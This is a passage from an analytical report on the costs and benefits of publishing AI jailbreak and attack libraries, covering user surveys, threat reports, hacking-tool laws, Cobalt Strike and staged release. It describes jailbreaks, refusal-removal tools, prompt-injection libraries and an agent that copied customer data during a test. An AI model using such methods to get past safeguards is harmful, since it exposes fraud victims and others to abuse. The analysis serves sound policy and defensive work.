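*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) gives a better idea of how common harmless motives are. It surveyed a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in mid-2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter of these, 231 people, had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, including one who wanted a gory scene for a book. Entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and looking for specific information were about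 equally common reasons.

These respondents were chatbot users, and probably few had ever installed an attack library. Someone planning a crime could also have truthfully chosen "seeking specific information".

Reading people's conversations doesn't settle how many users are defenders either. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analysed 2.2 million chatbot conversations but did not try to classify users by intent, because intent is hard to measure reliably. It counted a successful jailbreak whenever software rated both the user's messages and the model's replies as toxic, which happened in 36,288 conversations, or 1.6%. By this rule, a gory scene might count as a jailbreak, while a fraudster's polite request for a convincing email from a bank would not.

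### Criminals and published jailbreaks

Companies that run hosted models can see some malicious use directly. Fortune (2025) described a Google report about a group that tried several publicly available jailbreak prompts on Gemini, Google's chatbot, to get code for flooding a website with traffic. Google said its safeguards had restricted such content, so the published prompts apparently helped the group little on that occasion.

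In November 2025, Google described FRUITSHELL, a publicly available program that gives an intruder remote control of a computer. Google had seen attackers use it in real operations. The program contains prompts meant to get it past security products that use language models, so the published attack targets AI systems used for defense.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives examples from the following May. A group called UNC2814 asked Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while it looked for flaws in routers and other devices. Anyone could write such a prompt without a library. Another group, which Google suspected of links to China, used HexStrike and Strix, a similar agentic framework, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. Evidence that criminals and spies benefit from published tools is stronger for agentic frameworks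 than for jailbreak libraries.

Reports like these can't show what proportion of a tool's users are malicious. A provider sees only the activity on its own servers, so it would miss a criminal who removed the refusals from a downloaded open-weight model. It also has little reason to write about the students and testers who used the same prompts harmlessly. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers most often use language models for research and troubleshooting, as other people do, so much misuse needs no jailbreak.

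### Stars, forks and downloads

Toolmakers often cite a project's popularity as a sign that it is useful. On GitHub, a star is little more than a bookmark, and someone who forks a project may never run it. Journalists, security testers and thieves can all star or fork a project, so neither count measures how many users are defenders.

Download counts can also mislead because automated systems download software repeatedly. Suppose a company tests its chatbot every night and reinstalls garak each time. The company adds 365 downloads in a year, while a fraudster who installs it once adds one. If the fraudster passes copies to ten friends, the count doesn't change.

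User ratings have a similar problem. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) explains that logged-in users of Jailbreak Chat could vote prompts up if they worked and down if they failed. The total was a reasonable guide to how well a prompt had worked, but it did not show who was voting, because testers and fraudsters both want prompts that work.

### Weighing defenders against malicious users

The argument can still be tested without knowing the exact mix of users. Suppose a tool has D defenders, who use it to fix weaknesses, and M malicious users, who use it to hurt others. Everyone else is harmless. Publication lowers total harm if

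D × b > M × c × h.

Here b is the average harm each defender prevents because the tool is openly available, and h is the average harm each malicious user does with it. The counterfactual share, c, is the fraction of h that would not have happened without publication. If attackers would have done half of that harm with another tool, c is 0.5.

In this invented example, a tool has 1,000 users, of whom 30 are defenders, 70 are malicious and 900 are other harmless users. A unit of harm might be one hijacked email account.

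| Invented case | Harm prevented | Harm added | Result of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 50, h = 40, c = 0.5 | 30 × 50 = 1,500 | 70 × 0.5 × 40 = 1,400 | 100 units less harm |
| Attackers have fewer alternatives, so c = 0.8 | 1,500 | 70 × 0.8 × 40 = 2,240 | 740 units more harm |
| No fix is possible, so b = 5 (c = 0.5) | 30 × 5 = 150 | 1,400 | 1,250 units more harm |

In the first case, publication does slightly more good than harm even though only 3% of users are defenders. The result would reverse if c rose above about 0.54, and nobody can estimate c that precisely for a real tool. The third case resembles that of refusal-removal tools, whose users don't want the repair a defender might offer.

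The 900 harmless users do not affect the result. If there were 9,000 of them, defenders would be a much smaller fraction of all users, but the harm prevented and the harm added would be the same. The result depends instead on the number of defenders for each malicious user. With defenders still at 30 out of 1,000 users, and b, c and h as in the first case, publication adds 200 units of harm if 10 of the others are malicious and 18,800 if 940 are. Most users are not defenders in either example, so that fact can't settle whether to publish.

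Users who mean no harm still matter if their actions harm others. If the 900 caused an average of 0.2 units of harm each, they would add 180 units, enough to reverse the first result. For example, the researcher who ran ARTEX in a test environment apparently meant no harm, but the agent copied WorkOS's customer data. A provider might also respond to thousands of playful jailbreaks by making its model refuse more, which would inconvenience people who never tried one.

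Users who aren't defenders can also bring benefits. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes how a social media user might reply to a suspected bot with an instruction meant to override its original ones. If the account carries out some unrelated task, other readers learn that it is a machine. The user isn't repairing anything, so isn't a defender in the sense used here, but may still weaken a propaganda campaign. Ordinary users can help developers too. The chat logs behind *WildTeaming at Scale* contained about eleven times as many kinds of jailbreak trick as a well-known collection of ready-made jailbreaks. But providers have such logs whether or not anyone publishes a library, so only part of this benefit counts in favor of publication.

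### What the numbers might be for AI attack libraries

Probably only a small share of misuse through simple jailbreaks depends on a published library. The hacking group UNC2814 needed only to give the model a made-up job. Criminals can also buy services such as Xanthorox on an underground market for jailbreaks, which Google described in February 2026. A free library could still save some of them money.

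The share may be much larger for complicated attacks. Creo and colleagues compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations on measures such as length, range of vocabulary and how predictable the text was. They found little difference, even among people who had gathered to break chatbots. They warned that researchers might develop more sophisticated attacks than users devise themselves, which ordinary people could then copy.

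That warning is plausible, but the finding behind it is weaker than it looks because Creo and colleagues counted only conversations in which the user's own words were toxic. Elaborate jailbreaks often hide the harmful request, so this rule may have excluded the most complicated attacks. Still, probably very few criminals would have invented an attack like Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which got past Anthropic's filters, so publishing its working code would add more harm than publishing another role-playing prompt.

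The average harm per malicious user depends partly on how often the published attacks work. *PrompTrend* (2025) reported success rates of 2.8% for jailbreaks from Discord, 2.1% for those from Reddit and 1.3% for those from GitHub. A single Discord prompt will therefore usually fail, but someone who tried 50 would have about a 76% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. The true chance is probably lower, because a model that resists one role-playing prompt is likely to resist similar ones. Still, a library that automates the attempts makes it easy to keep trying, so a low success rate per prompt doesn't mean the library is harmless.

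The benefit per defender also varies. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems attack and repair software in five environments whose flaws were not public. The systems scored higher at repair in two environments and at attack in the other three. In a further experiment, after a defender had stopped the original exploit, another exploit worked in 92 of 524 test intervals (about 18%). The scores measure AI systems working alone, so they don't show how much a published tool helps people. But the further experiment is a good reason not to credit a defender who blocks one attack on a flaw with preventing all of them.

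### When averages mislead

A single vendor can do more good than all the other defenders together. Suppose 29 defenders each prevent 5 units of harm, and the thirtieth works for a company whose automatic update prevents 10,000. Together they prevent 10,145 units, more than the 1,400 that malicious users add. A researcher who interviewed ten of the thirty at random would miss that company two times out of three, and might conclude that the tool had hardly any defensive value.

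But the publisher could probably have told that company privately, as Chao and colleagues did when they sent their jailbreak prompts to leading AI companies before releasing them. If the company would have made the same update after a private message, the 10,000 units don't count as a benefit of open publication, and only the other 145 do. A vendor's fix that protects everyone therefore counts in favor of open release mainly when the vendor ignores private warnings. Firesheep is the best example, because earlier demonstrations had changed little.

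The benefit of releasing an attack library can grow more slowly than the number of defenders who use it. If twenty companies find the same jailbreak and report it to the same provider, the first report may provide nearly all the benefit. Twenty fraudsters using the library, however, may each find their own victims.

Many ordinary defenders might also have obtained the tool, or something as good, from a colleague or a paid supplier. Suppose 24 of the 30 defenders in the first example would have done so. Only the other six then benefit from open release, by 50 units each, so the total benefit falls from 1,500 to 300. Supporters of publication usually argue that criminals would have had equivalent tools anyway, but they less often make the same adjustment for defenders. Estimates of harm and benefit should assume the same alternative to open release. If the tool would have circulated privately,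 some criminals would have got leaked copies, which lowers c. With c at 0.2, open release would add 560 units of harm, still more than the 300 it would prevent.

Rare catastrophes are harder to include in the calculation, because a good record so far is weak evidence about them. Suppose 69 of the 70 malicious users each do 40 units of harm, and the last has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing 10 million. With c at 0.5, the 69 add 1,380 units and the last adds an expected 5,000, far more than the 1,500 that defenders prevent. Yet if someone published a thousand such tools, about 999 would cause no catastrophe, and each of those would appear to have prevented slightly more harm than it caused.

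This case is most plausible for a refusal-removal tool used on a capable open-weight model that contains very dangerous knowledge. It is less plausible for a prompt that a provider can block within days. But people can imagine a small chance of disaster from almost any publication, including a textbook, and can also imagine a defender who prevents one. If the chance in the example were one in 100,000, the expected harm would fall to 1,430 units, and the benefits of publishing would again exceed it. The estimate therefore needs evidence, such as a measurement of what the model can do without its refusals, because otherwise the conclusion depends on who chose the number.

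### Gains and losses to different people

Suppose the 1,500 units of harm prevented in the first example would have fallen on customers of large companies with security staff, and the 1,400 units of added harm fall on patients of small hospitals. Total harm is lower, but the patients are worse off and did not agree to it. John Rawls objected to utilitarianism on similar grounds in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that it treats gains and losses to separate people as though they all happened to one person. The example is plausible if Bejtlich was right about the "security one percent".

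Whether the publisher releases or withholds the tool, some people are worse off without having consented. If the publisher withheld it, the companies' customers would suffer the 1,500 units of harm that defenders could have prevented with it.

The two choices may still not be morally equal. Many people think that handing out something that helps an attacker is worse than failing to hand out something that helps a defender, even though the attacker decides what to do with it. Someone who agrees could give added harm more weight than prevented harm. In the first example, giving added harm just 10% more weight raises the 1,400 units to 1,540, and publication no longer passes the test.

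A better defence of adding up gains and losses starts from each person's risk before anyone knows who the victims will be. Suppose everyone has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being defrauded in a given year, and publishing a jailbreak lowers that chance to 9 in 1,000 by letting a provider improve its filters. Each person then has a reason to accept publication for their own sake, because it lowers their own risk and nobody's risk rises to protect someone else.

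Suppose publication lowers the risk to 6 in 1,000 for half the population and raises it to 13 in 1,000 for the other half. The average falls to 9.5, but half the people have good reason to object. This uneven result is more likely when defences vary widely, as they do among owners of old servers. It is also likely when criminals use private copies of an open-weight model that no provider can fix. The objection to summing risks across people is therefore weaker for jailbreaks of hosted models, which the provider can fix, than for most other published attacks.

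Some harm also falls on the person who chose to use the tool. Inie and colleagues separated harms to the person writing the prompt from harms to others. One interviewee didn't think it mattered if a private chatbot said something rude that only the person who had provoked it would see. It seems reasonable to leave such harm out of the total, or at least count it for less. But interviewees also mentioned phone scams and targeted phishing, whose victims had no say, and models that suggested self-harm to people who hadn't asked for it.

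Even harms to one person are hard to add, because there is no agreed number of hijacked email accounts that equals one cancelled operation. The inequality is more useful as a minimum test than as a complete justification. If a tool fails the test, its publisher may still appeal to free expression or scientific openness, but can't honestly say that publication makes people safer. Even if it passes, the publisher still owes something to the people who bear the added harm, and could reduce that harm by giving small hospitals a way to detect the tool before its release.

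## Rules and restricted release as alternatives to open publication

Besides warning the people most at risk, a publisher can reduce harm by controlling who gets a tool or by releasing only part of it. Criminal law, export controls and the rules of hosting sites already limit how a publisher can release a tool, because they distinguish testing tools from criminal ones. Different rules classify a tool by what its developer made it for, what its supplier expected people to do with it, or whether people are using it to do damage now.

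### What the developer made it for

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on computer crime, obliges member countries to ban some hacking tools (reprinted with the drafters' explanatory report in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, 2025). The article covers any program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" any of four offences: breaking into a computer, intercepting private communications, damaging data, or seriously disrupting a system. The ban applies only if the person who makes or distributes the program intends it to be used for such an offence, and it excludes tools for authorised testing.

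The drafters debated the word "primarily" at length. They considered banning only programs with no use except crime, but thought prosecutors could rarely prove that. They also rejected a ban on every program a criminal might use, because then only the owner's state of mind would distinguish a criminal from a tester. They expected their compromise to exclude most dual-use tools, those with both lawful and criminal uses.

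In 2007 Germany added Section 202c to its Criminal Code, making it an offence to prepare a computer break-in by making or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit one. Three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court: the managing director of a penetration-testing firm, a Berlin professor who let students download tools such as the network scanner Nmap from his homepage, and a Linux user who had Nmap on his computer. The professor had heard that a few students misused the tools. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that a program's purpose depends on the situation in which someone uses it. It added that criminals could still get such tools from abroad, while people trying to improve security would find their work harder.

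On 18 May 2009, the court declined to hear the complaints because it found that section 202c did not threaten the complainants' work (BVerfG, 2009). The judges held that the section covers a program only if its developer wrote or modified it to commit these crimes and showed that intention outwardly, for example through the program's design or through advertising plainly aimed at illegal use. A program is not covered just because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime.

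The testing firm also collected real malware from dubious internet forums. The judges said its staff could obtain such programs and share them within the company for tests that clients had authorised. But someone who posts real malware for anyone to download may be guilty, even if their own aim is lawful, when they expect and accept that some downloaders will commit crimes.

Open publication therefore matters only once a program counts as malware. Posting Nmap publicly is lawful, but posting can be a sign of guilt if the developer meant the program for break-ins. Back Orifice would have been a harder case than Nmap, because the Cult of the Dead Cow advertised that the program could hide from the computer's owner.

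### What the supplier expected

Under section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, it is a crime to supply a program intending someone to use it for an offence under the Act, or "believing that it is likely to be used" that way. The second test does not depend on the developer's aim. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

The Act does not define "likely". The Crown Prosecution Service says in its guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, that a supplier must believe misuse is likely, not merely suspect it. It tells prosecutors to consider what the program does and whether the supplier thought about who would use it, for example by sending it to a vetted list of security professionals instead of posting it openly. They should also ask whether the developer made it solely for crime, whether it sells widely through legitimate channels, whether it has many lawful users and a large installed base,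 and how its criminal use compares with its original purpose.

Metasploit would do well on most of these questions today, but it would have done much worse in 2003, when it had 11 exploits and hardly any users. A new tool can't yet have many lawful users, and a free one isn't sold through any channel. The guidance is therefore more reassuring for publishers of established products than for someone releasing a first version.

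It also doesn't specify whether "likely" refers to the library as a whole or to each copy. Suppose 10,000 people download a library and one in 200 is a criminal. Somebody will almost certainly misuse the library, but any particular copy will probably never be used in a crime. If "likely" refers to the library as a whole, nearly every public attack tool could put its publisher at risk. If it refers to each copy, the publisher's risk depends on the mix of users, which is unknown.

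Rapid7 (2021) asked the Home Office to exempt programs that meet certain conditions, including that they have legitimate uses and that their creator or supplier intended them for such uses. The exemption would bring British law closer to the German ruling and would also protect Rapid7's own product, Metasploit.

### Exports and hosting sites

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty countries to coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. In December 2013 they added controls on software for creating, operating or delivering "intrusion software", partly out of concern about companies selling spyware to repressive governments. Security researchers feared that they would need an export licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its product. In December 2017 the members narrowed the controls by changing the broad wording about operating and communicating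 with intrusion software to "command and control", and by exempting technical information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

The arrangement also exempts software in the public domain, defined here as software that anyone may pass on without restriction. A developer who posts an attack tool publicly therefore needs no export licence under these rules, while a company that sells a similar tool to a few vetted foreign customers may need one. The control suits the spyware trade it was meant for, but it gives developers of borderline tools a small reason to prefer open release.

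GitHub, where developers publish most of the tools discussed here, changed its rules after a dispute in March 2021. It had removed a proof of concept for flaws in Microsoft Exchange that attackers were exploiting at the time, and many researchers objected, particularly because Microsoft owns GitHub. After a month of public comment, GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced a new policy that explicitly permits dual-use security research.

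GitHub forbids using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause "technical harms", for example by delivering malware to victims or directing infected machines. It lists these harms as overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service and data loss, and counts them only where there was no dual-use purpose before the abuse. According to The Hacker News (2021), GitHub may still put dual-use material behind a login if abuse becomes active and widespread, and may remove it as a last resort. ARTEX had probably reached that point by October 2026, but its developer withdrew it. A login requirement would have done little about the copies, though it might have slowed casual downloading.

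The table applies each test to two kinds of AI attack library.

| Test | Red-teaming library such as garak | Refusal-removal tool such as Heretic |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (Budapest Convention, German section 202c) | Passes, because its developers built it to find and report weaknesses | Probably passes, because changing one's own copy of a model is none of the listed offences |
| Likely use (UK section 3A) | Probably passes, with some doubt about a new library that has few lawful users | Uncertain, because the section also covers a program that helps somebody commit an offence |
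| Type of software and manner of release (Wassenaar) | Exempt while it is public | Exempt while it is public, and probably not intrusion software anyway |
| Active harm (GitHub) | Allowed, though GitHub could restrict it if abuse became widespread | Allowed, since a fraudulent email, for example, is not on the list of technical harms |

Heretic fares nearly as well as garak under these rules, mainly because they protect computers. Its worst uses would harm people in other ways, such as by helping someone write to fraud victims, and Article 6 does not extend to the convention's separate article on fraud. A library of prompt injections could face more legal risk than either tool. If its developer advertised it as a way to make other people's assistants hand over their users' email, its purpose would be unauthorised access to someone else's data.

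Other laws may fill part of the gap. The Crown Prosecution Service notes that making or supplying articles for use in fraud carries up to ten years in prison, five times the maximum under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act. That offence might cover someone who sells a jailbroken model to fraudsters, but it is much harder to apply to a developer who posts a general tool and knows nothing about who downloads it. The law mostly leaves such a developer free to decide whether to publish.

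### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike, a commercial command-and-control tool, is the longest test of restricted release. Raphael Mudge, an American security engineer, released it in 2012 so that red teams could imitate a patient intruder. Customers paid several thousand dollars a year per user, and the vendor checked buyers before supplying them. HelpSystems, now called Fortra, bought the product in 2020.

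Some criminals got around the vetting by stealing or buying licensed copies, then removed the protections and shared the result. In late 2020 someone posted what appeared to be the product's reconstructed source code on GitHub. Recorded Future's count of servers that year suggested that vetting had not made the product rare among attackers.

However, it had made lawful copies different from unlawful ones, because paying customers received updates while cracked copies usually lagged behind. In November 2022 Google published detection rules for dozens of older versions but not the current one, so that security products could block most criminals without blocking most testers. This would not work with a free tool, because criminals and legitimate testers would both download the latest version.

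The owners could also go to court. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share security information, to have internet providers take servers running cracked copies offline. Their case relied partly on copyright, since the criminals had copied and altered Microsoft's and Fortra's code. Microsoft said that ransomware families associated with these copies had been used in more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

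Police followed in 2024 with Operation Morpheus, which Britain's National Crime Agency led and Europol coordinated. In the last week of June, investigators reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers had taken down 593 by the end of the week. Police have to repeat such operations because an attacker can rent another server within minutes.

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in the wild had fallen by 80% over two years. ITPro reported this as an 80% cut in daily malicious use, achieved by a Fortra and Microsoft campaign across more than 200 malicious domains, and did not say who had measured it. A fall in copies is not quite the same as a fall in daily use, and neither measures the number of victims. Fortra could count only the copies it found, and it had a commercial interest in showing that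 it controlled its product.

Even if the figure is right, some attackers may simply have changed tools. The free tool Sliver was already a popular substitute. ITPro reported that the security firm Straiker compared Villager to Cobalt Strike in 2025, when Villager had more than 10,000 downloads in about two months. Knowing whether the campaign made people safer would require counting attacks with all such tools before and after it.

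Cobalt Strike is still fairly good evidence for restriction, though not for vetting by itself. Vetting buyers failed for about a decade. Misuse declined after companies and police spent years removing illegal copies, and part of that work was possible because the company owned the code. The developers of garak and PyRIT gave up this option when they chose licences that let anyone copy and change the software. A laboratory that wants to pursue misusers later has to choose a more restrictive licence before its first release.

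### Vetted access to AI tools and models

ThreatBook took a more restrictive course with agentic frameworks when it closed the free version of CyberStrikeAI. Infosecurity Magazine reported that ThreatBook supplies the "Pro" editions of CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX only to verified enterprises, through a service called RedAgents, and reserves the right to cut off customers who misuse them. The company said only security teams should use the most advanced attack technology. However, checking that a customer is a real business does not show which systems it will attack, and ThreatBook can revoke access only after it notices misuse. The rule also excludes lawful users who are not enterprises, such as students and many independent researchers.

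Providers of hosted models can control access more tightly, because the model never leaves their servers. In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a selected group of technology and security companies, and organisations that maintain important software, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began that February, relied more on applications. People and companies that verified their identity could get more help with security work than ordinary users. Heldt and colleagues used another such route, Daybreak Blue, to test GPT-6 Sol.

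A selected group is small enough for the provider to know its members, but it will consist mostly of large organisations. Accepting applications can reach more defenders, but it also lets in some malicious people whose documents look good. In both arrangements the provider can watch for suspicious requests and close an account, which Cobalt Strike's owner could not do to a cracked copy. Thieves can still use a vetted customer's account, as the group that used ARTEX to steal access keys shows.

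Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, gave both sides of the argument in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*. She thinks the strongest case for restriction is that a capable model makes years of expertise available to anyone. The most advanced state groups already have that expertise, so the worry is about everyone else. Restrictions will not stop a determined attacker, but they can make attacks harder and give defenders more time.

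She nevertheless thinks restriction hurts defenders more. The same ability that helps write an exploit also helps people find flaws, judge how serious they are and repair them. Large companies and rich government agencies can hire staff to make up for a model they can't use, but small firms and public bodies can't. She compares this to the export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she says mainly delayed defenders.

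Baloo's objection partly answers Bejtlich, who doubted that poorly staffed organisations could learn anything from attack tools. If a model can find the flaw, explain it and draft the repair, a school's only administrator may benefit in a way that was impossible with Empire. However, the same model makes an unskilled criminal more dangerous, which is why access was restricted. Her claim that attackers rarely have to worry about budgets also seems too strong for ordinary gangs, whose time and money are limited.

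Whether restricting a model gains time depends on what people can get without permission. In the attack tests by Heldt and colleagues, scored from 0 to 1, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 averaged 0.593 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.600. The system they reached through Daybreak Blue averaged 0.133, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 also had the best repair score of the seven systems, 0.315. The researchers chose software from their own areas of expertise and made at most ten comparisons per system, so these rankings could easily change. But if an open-weight model is roughly as good at attack as the best hosted ones, restricting a hosted model mostly inconveniences people who obey the rules. The case for restricting a model that is far ahead is better, but it weakens as open-weight models catch up.

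Some of the unfairness Baloo describes is avoidable. A small hospital does not need its own account if the firm that tests its systems has one, and a provider could give such firms free access. Volunteers are harder to include, because someone who maintains a program that thousands of hospitals rely on may have no employer to vouch for them. Some volunteers may also not want more people to have these models. Baloo mentions that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was taking a month off from reviewing vulnerability reports because AI had produced so many.

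### Releasing part of an attack library

Vetting treats a tool as one thing that a person either gets or doesn't get. An attack library has parts, and a publisher can treat them differently. The MLCommons team behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* set out a way to do this in October 2026. Maple and colleagues propose considering five things before releasing any benchmark material:

- severity, or how bad the harm could be
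- transferability, or whether the attack works on other models
- scalability, or how easily someone can repeat it in large numbers
- patchability, or whether anyone can repair the weakness
- the likely consequences further on

They also ask whether a release only documents a weakness or substantially reduces the effort, skill or money someone needs to exploit it. For example, stating that role-playing prompts often work only documents a weakness, while publishing a tested role-playing prompt saves the reader the work of writing one.

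Because nobody can recall a published result, Maple and colleagues treated every release decision as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm, not the typical one. This is a sensible way to treat rare catastrophes that averages conceal, but it is demanding, since almost any information has a bad worst case. They narrowed the test by asking, for each type of harm, whether the content has a lawful purpose and whether criminals are held back by a lack of information or a lack of materials. Advice on making a weapon adds little danger if the hard part is obtaining the ingredients.

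Their own release shows what can remain public. They published an overall grade for each of the eight models, along with results for each type of harm and each category of attack, averaged over all eight. Readers can learn that role-play and template prompts were among the most effective, but not which prompts the team used or which model was weakest against a particular prompt. These averages still help an attacker choose where to start, though anyone who has read a jailbreak forum would probably already know to start there.

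Child-safety experts advised the team that results for each model on child sexual exploitation would be useful to organisations working against it. The team expects to publish these later, but only with margins of error, which it could not yet calculate properly because its automated judges still made too many mistakes and it had only 24 starting requests for each type of harm. The risk that a number is wrong is a separate reason to withhold it from the risk that it is dangerous, and a good one when the number may damage a developer's reputation or mislead a buyer.

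Two other kinds of partial release keep more of the defensive value. A sanitised example shows how an attack is put together, so developers can recognise it, but leaves out the wording that makes it work. This protects less as models get better at supplying the missing words. Delayed release means publishing the findings now and the code later, as Moore usually did with exploits. The delay helps only if someone uses it to fix the weakness. A month may be enough for a hosted model, but even a year may make no difference for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

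### An invented library, component by component

Suppose a university laboratory has built a library with six components. The laboratory wants to help companies like the one that made the hospital's chatbot, without helping fraudsters much.

| Component | What matters most | Reasonable release |
|---|---|---|
| Program that sends prompts and records replies | Useless as an attack without prompts | Public |
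| 300 old templates from public websites | Transferable and easy to reuse, but already in circulation | Public, as a practice set |
| A new template that works on four hosted models and one open-weight model | Patchable on the hosted models only | Private reports now, a sanitised description later |
| Program that revises its attacks until a model gives in | Works on many models, and no single patch stops it | Vetted users, or a testing service |
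| Module that removes refusals from open-weight models | No repair for existing copies | Measurements only, unless equivalent tools are already public |
| Test results for 20 models | Help buyers, but also point attackers to weak models | Overall grades, with details averaged |

Publishing the sending program and the old templates is an easy decision, because they would let the hospital's chatbot company do most of the testing it needs. Publishing the templates adds some risk by collecting them in one place, but anyone who wants them can already find them. MLCommons does something similar with its ordinary safety benchmark, which has a public practice set and a private official test.

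The new template is a harder case because the criteria conflict. If the four providers block it within 30 days, publishing the wording afterwards would do little harm to their users and would let other researchers check the work. But the same wording would still work on every downloaded copy of the open-weight model. The laboratory could reasonably publish anyway if that model has little dangerous knowledge, but should keep the wording private if the model is very capable, even though four of the five developers have fixed the problem.

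Defenders might miss the program that revises its own attacks more than any other component because, as Nasr and colleagues showed, a filter that stops fixed attacks may still fail against adaptive ones. The laboratory could give the program to filter vendors, model developers and other universities after checking who they are. For smaller companies, it could run the program itself against chatbots they prove they own and send them the results. The hospital's supplier would learn whether its chatbot survives a determined attack, but would not receive the software. Testing costs money, though, and the laboratory would see sensitive details of every chatbot it tested.

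Whether to release the refusal-removal module depends largely on what other people have already published. If it does what Heretic does, withholding it prevents very little harm and publishing it adds little benefit. If it defeats a new safeguard that nobody else has beaten, release would give attackers a capability they lack. In that case, the laboratory could tell the safeguard's developers how the module works and publish only how much the altered model's answers improved. A government that doubted the figures could ask for a supervised test.

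These decisions also show that none of the five MLCommons criteria measures how much defenders would gain from a release, or whether they could get the same thing elsewhere. Severity, transferability and scalability describe only how bad an attack could be. A laboratory that used only these criteria would withhold the attack-revising program and never consider the testing service. Laboratories need to write down who would fix what with each component, as well as who might misuse it.

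Each component kept private makes independent checking harder. Maple and colleagues suggest secure archives and timestamped records so that authorised reviewers can settle disputes and researchers can prove who found something first. Access to their own withheld material has so far included a review of the attack code by an MLCommons member organisation, which is useful but not fully independent. A university laboratory would have to arrange something similar with much less money, and someone would have to keep judging access requests after the students who wrote the library had graduated.
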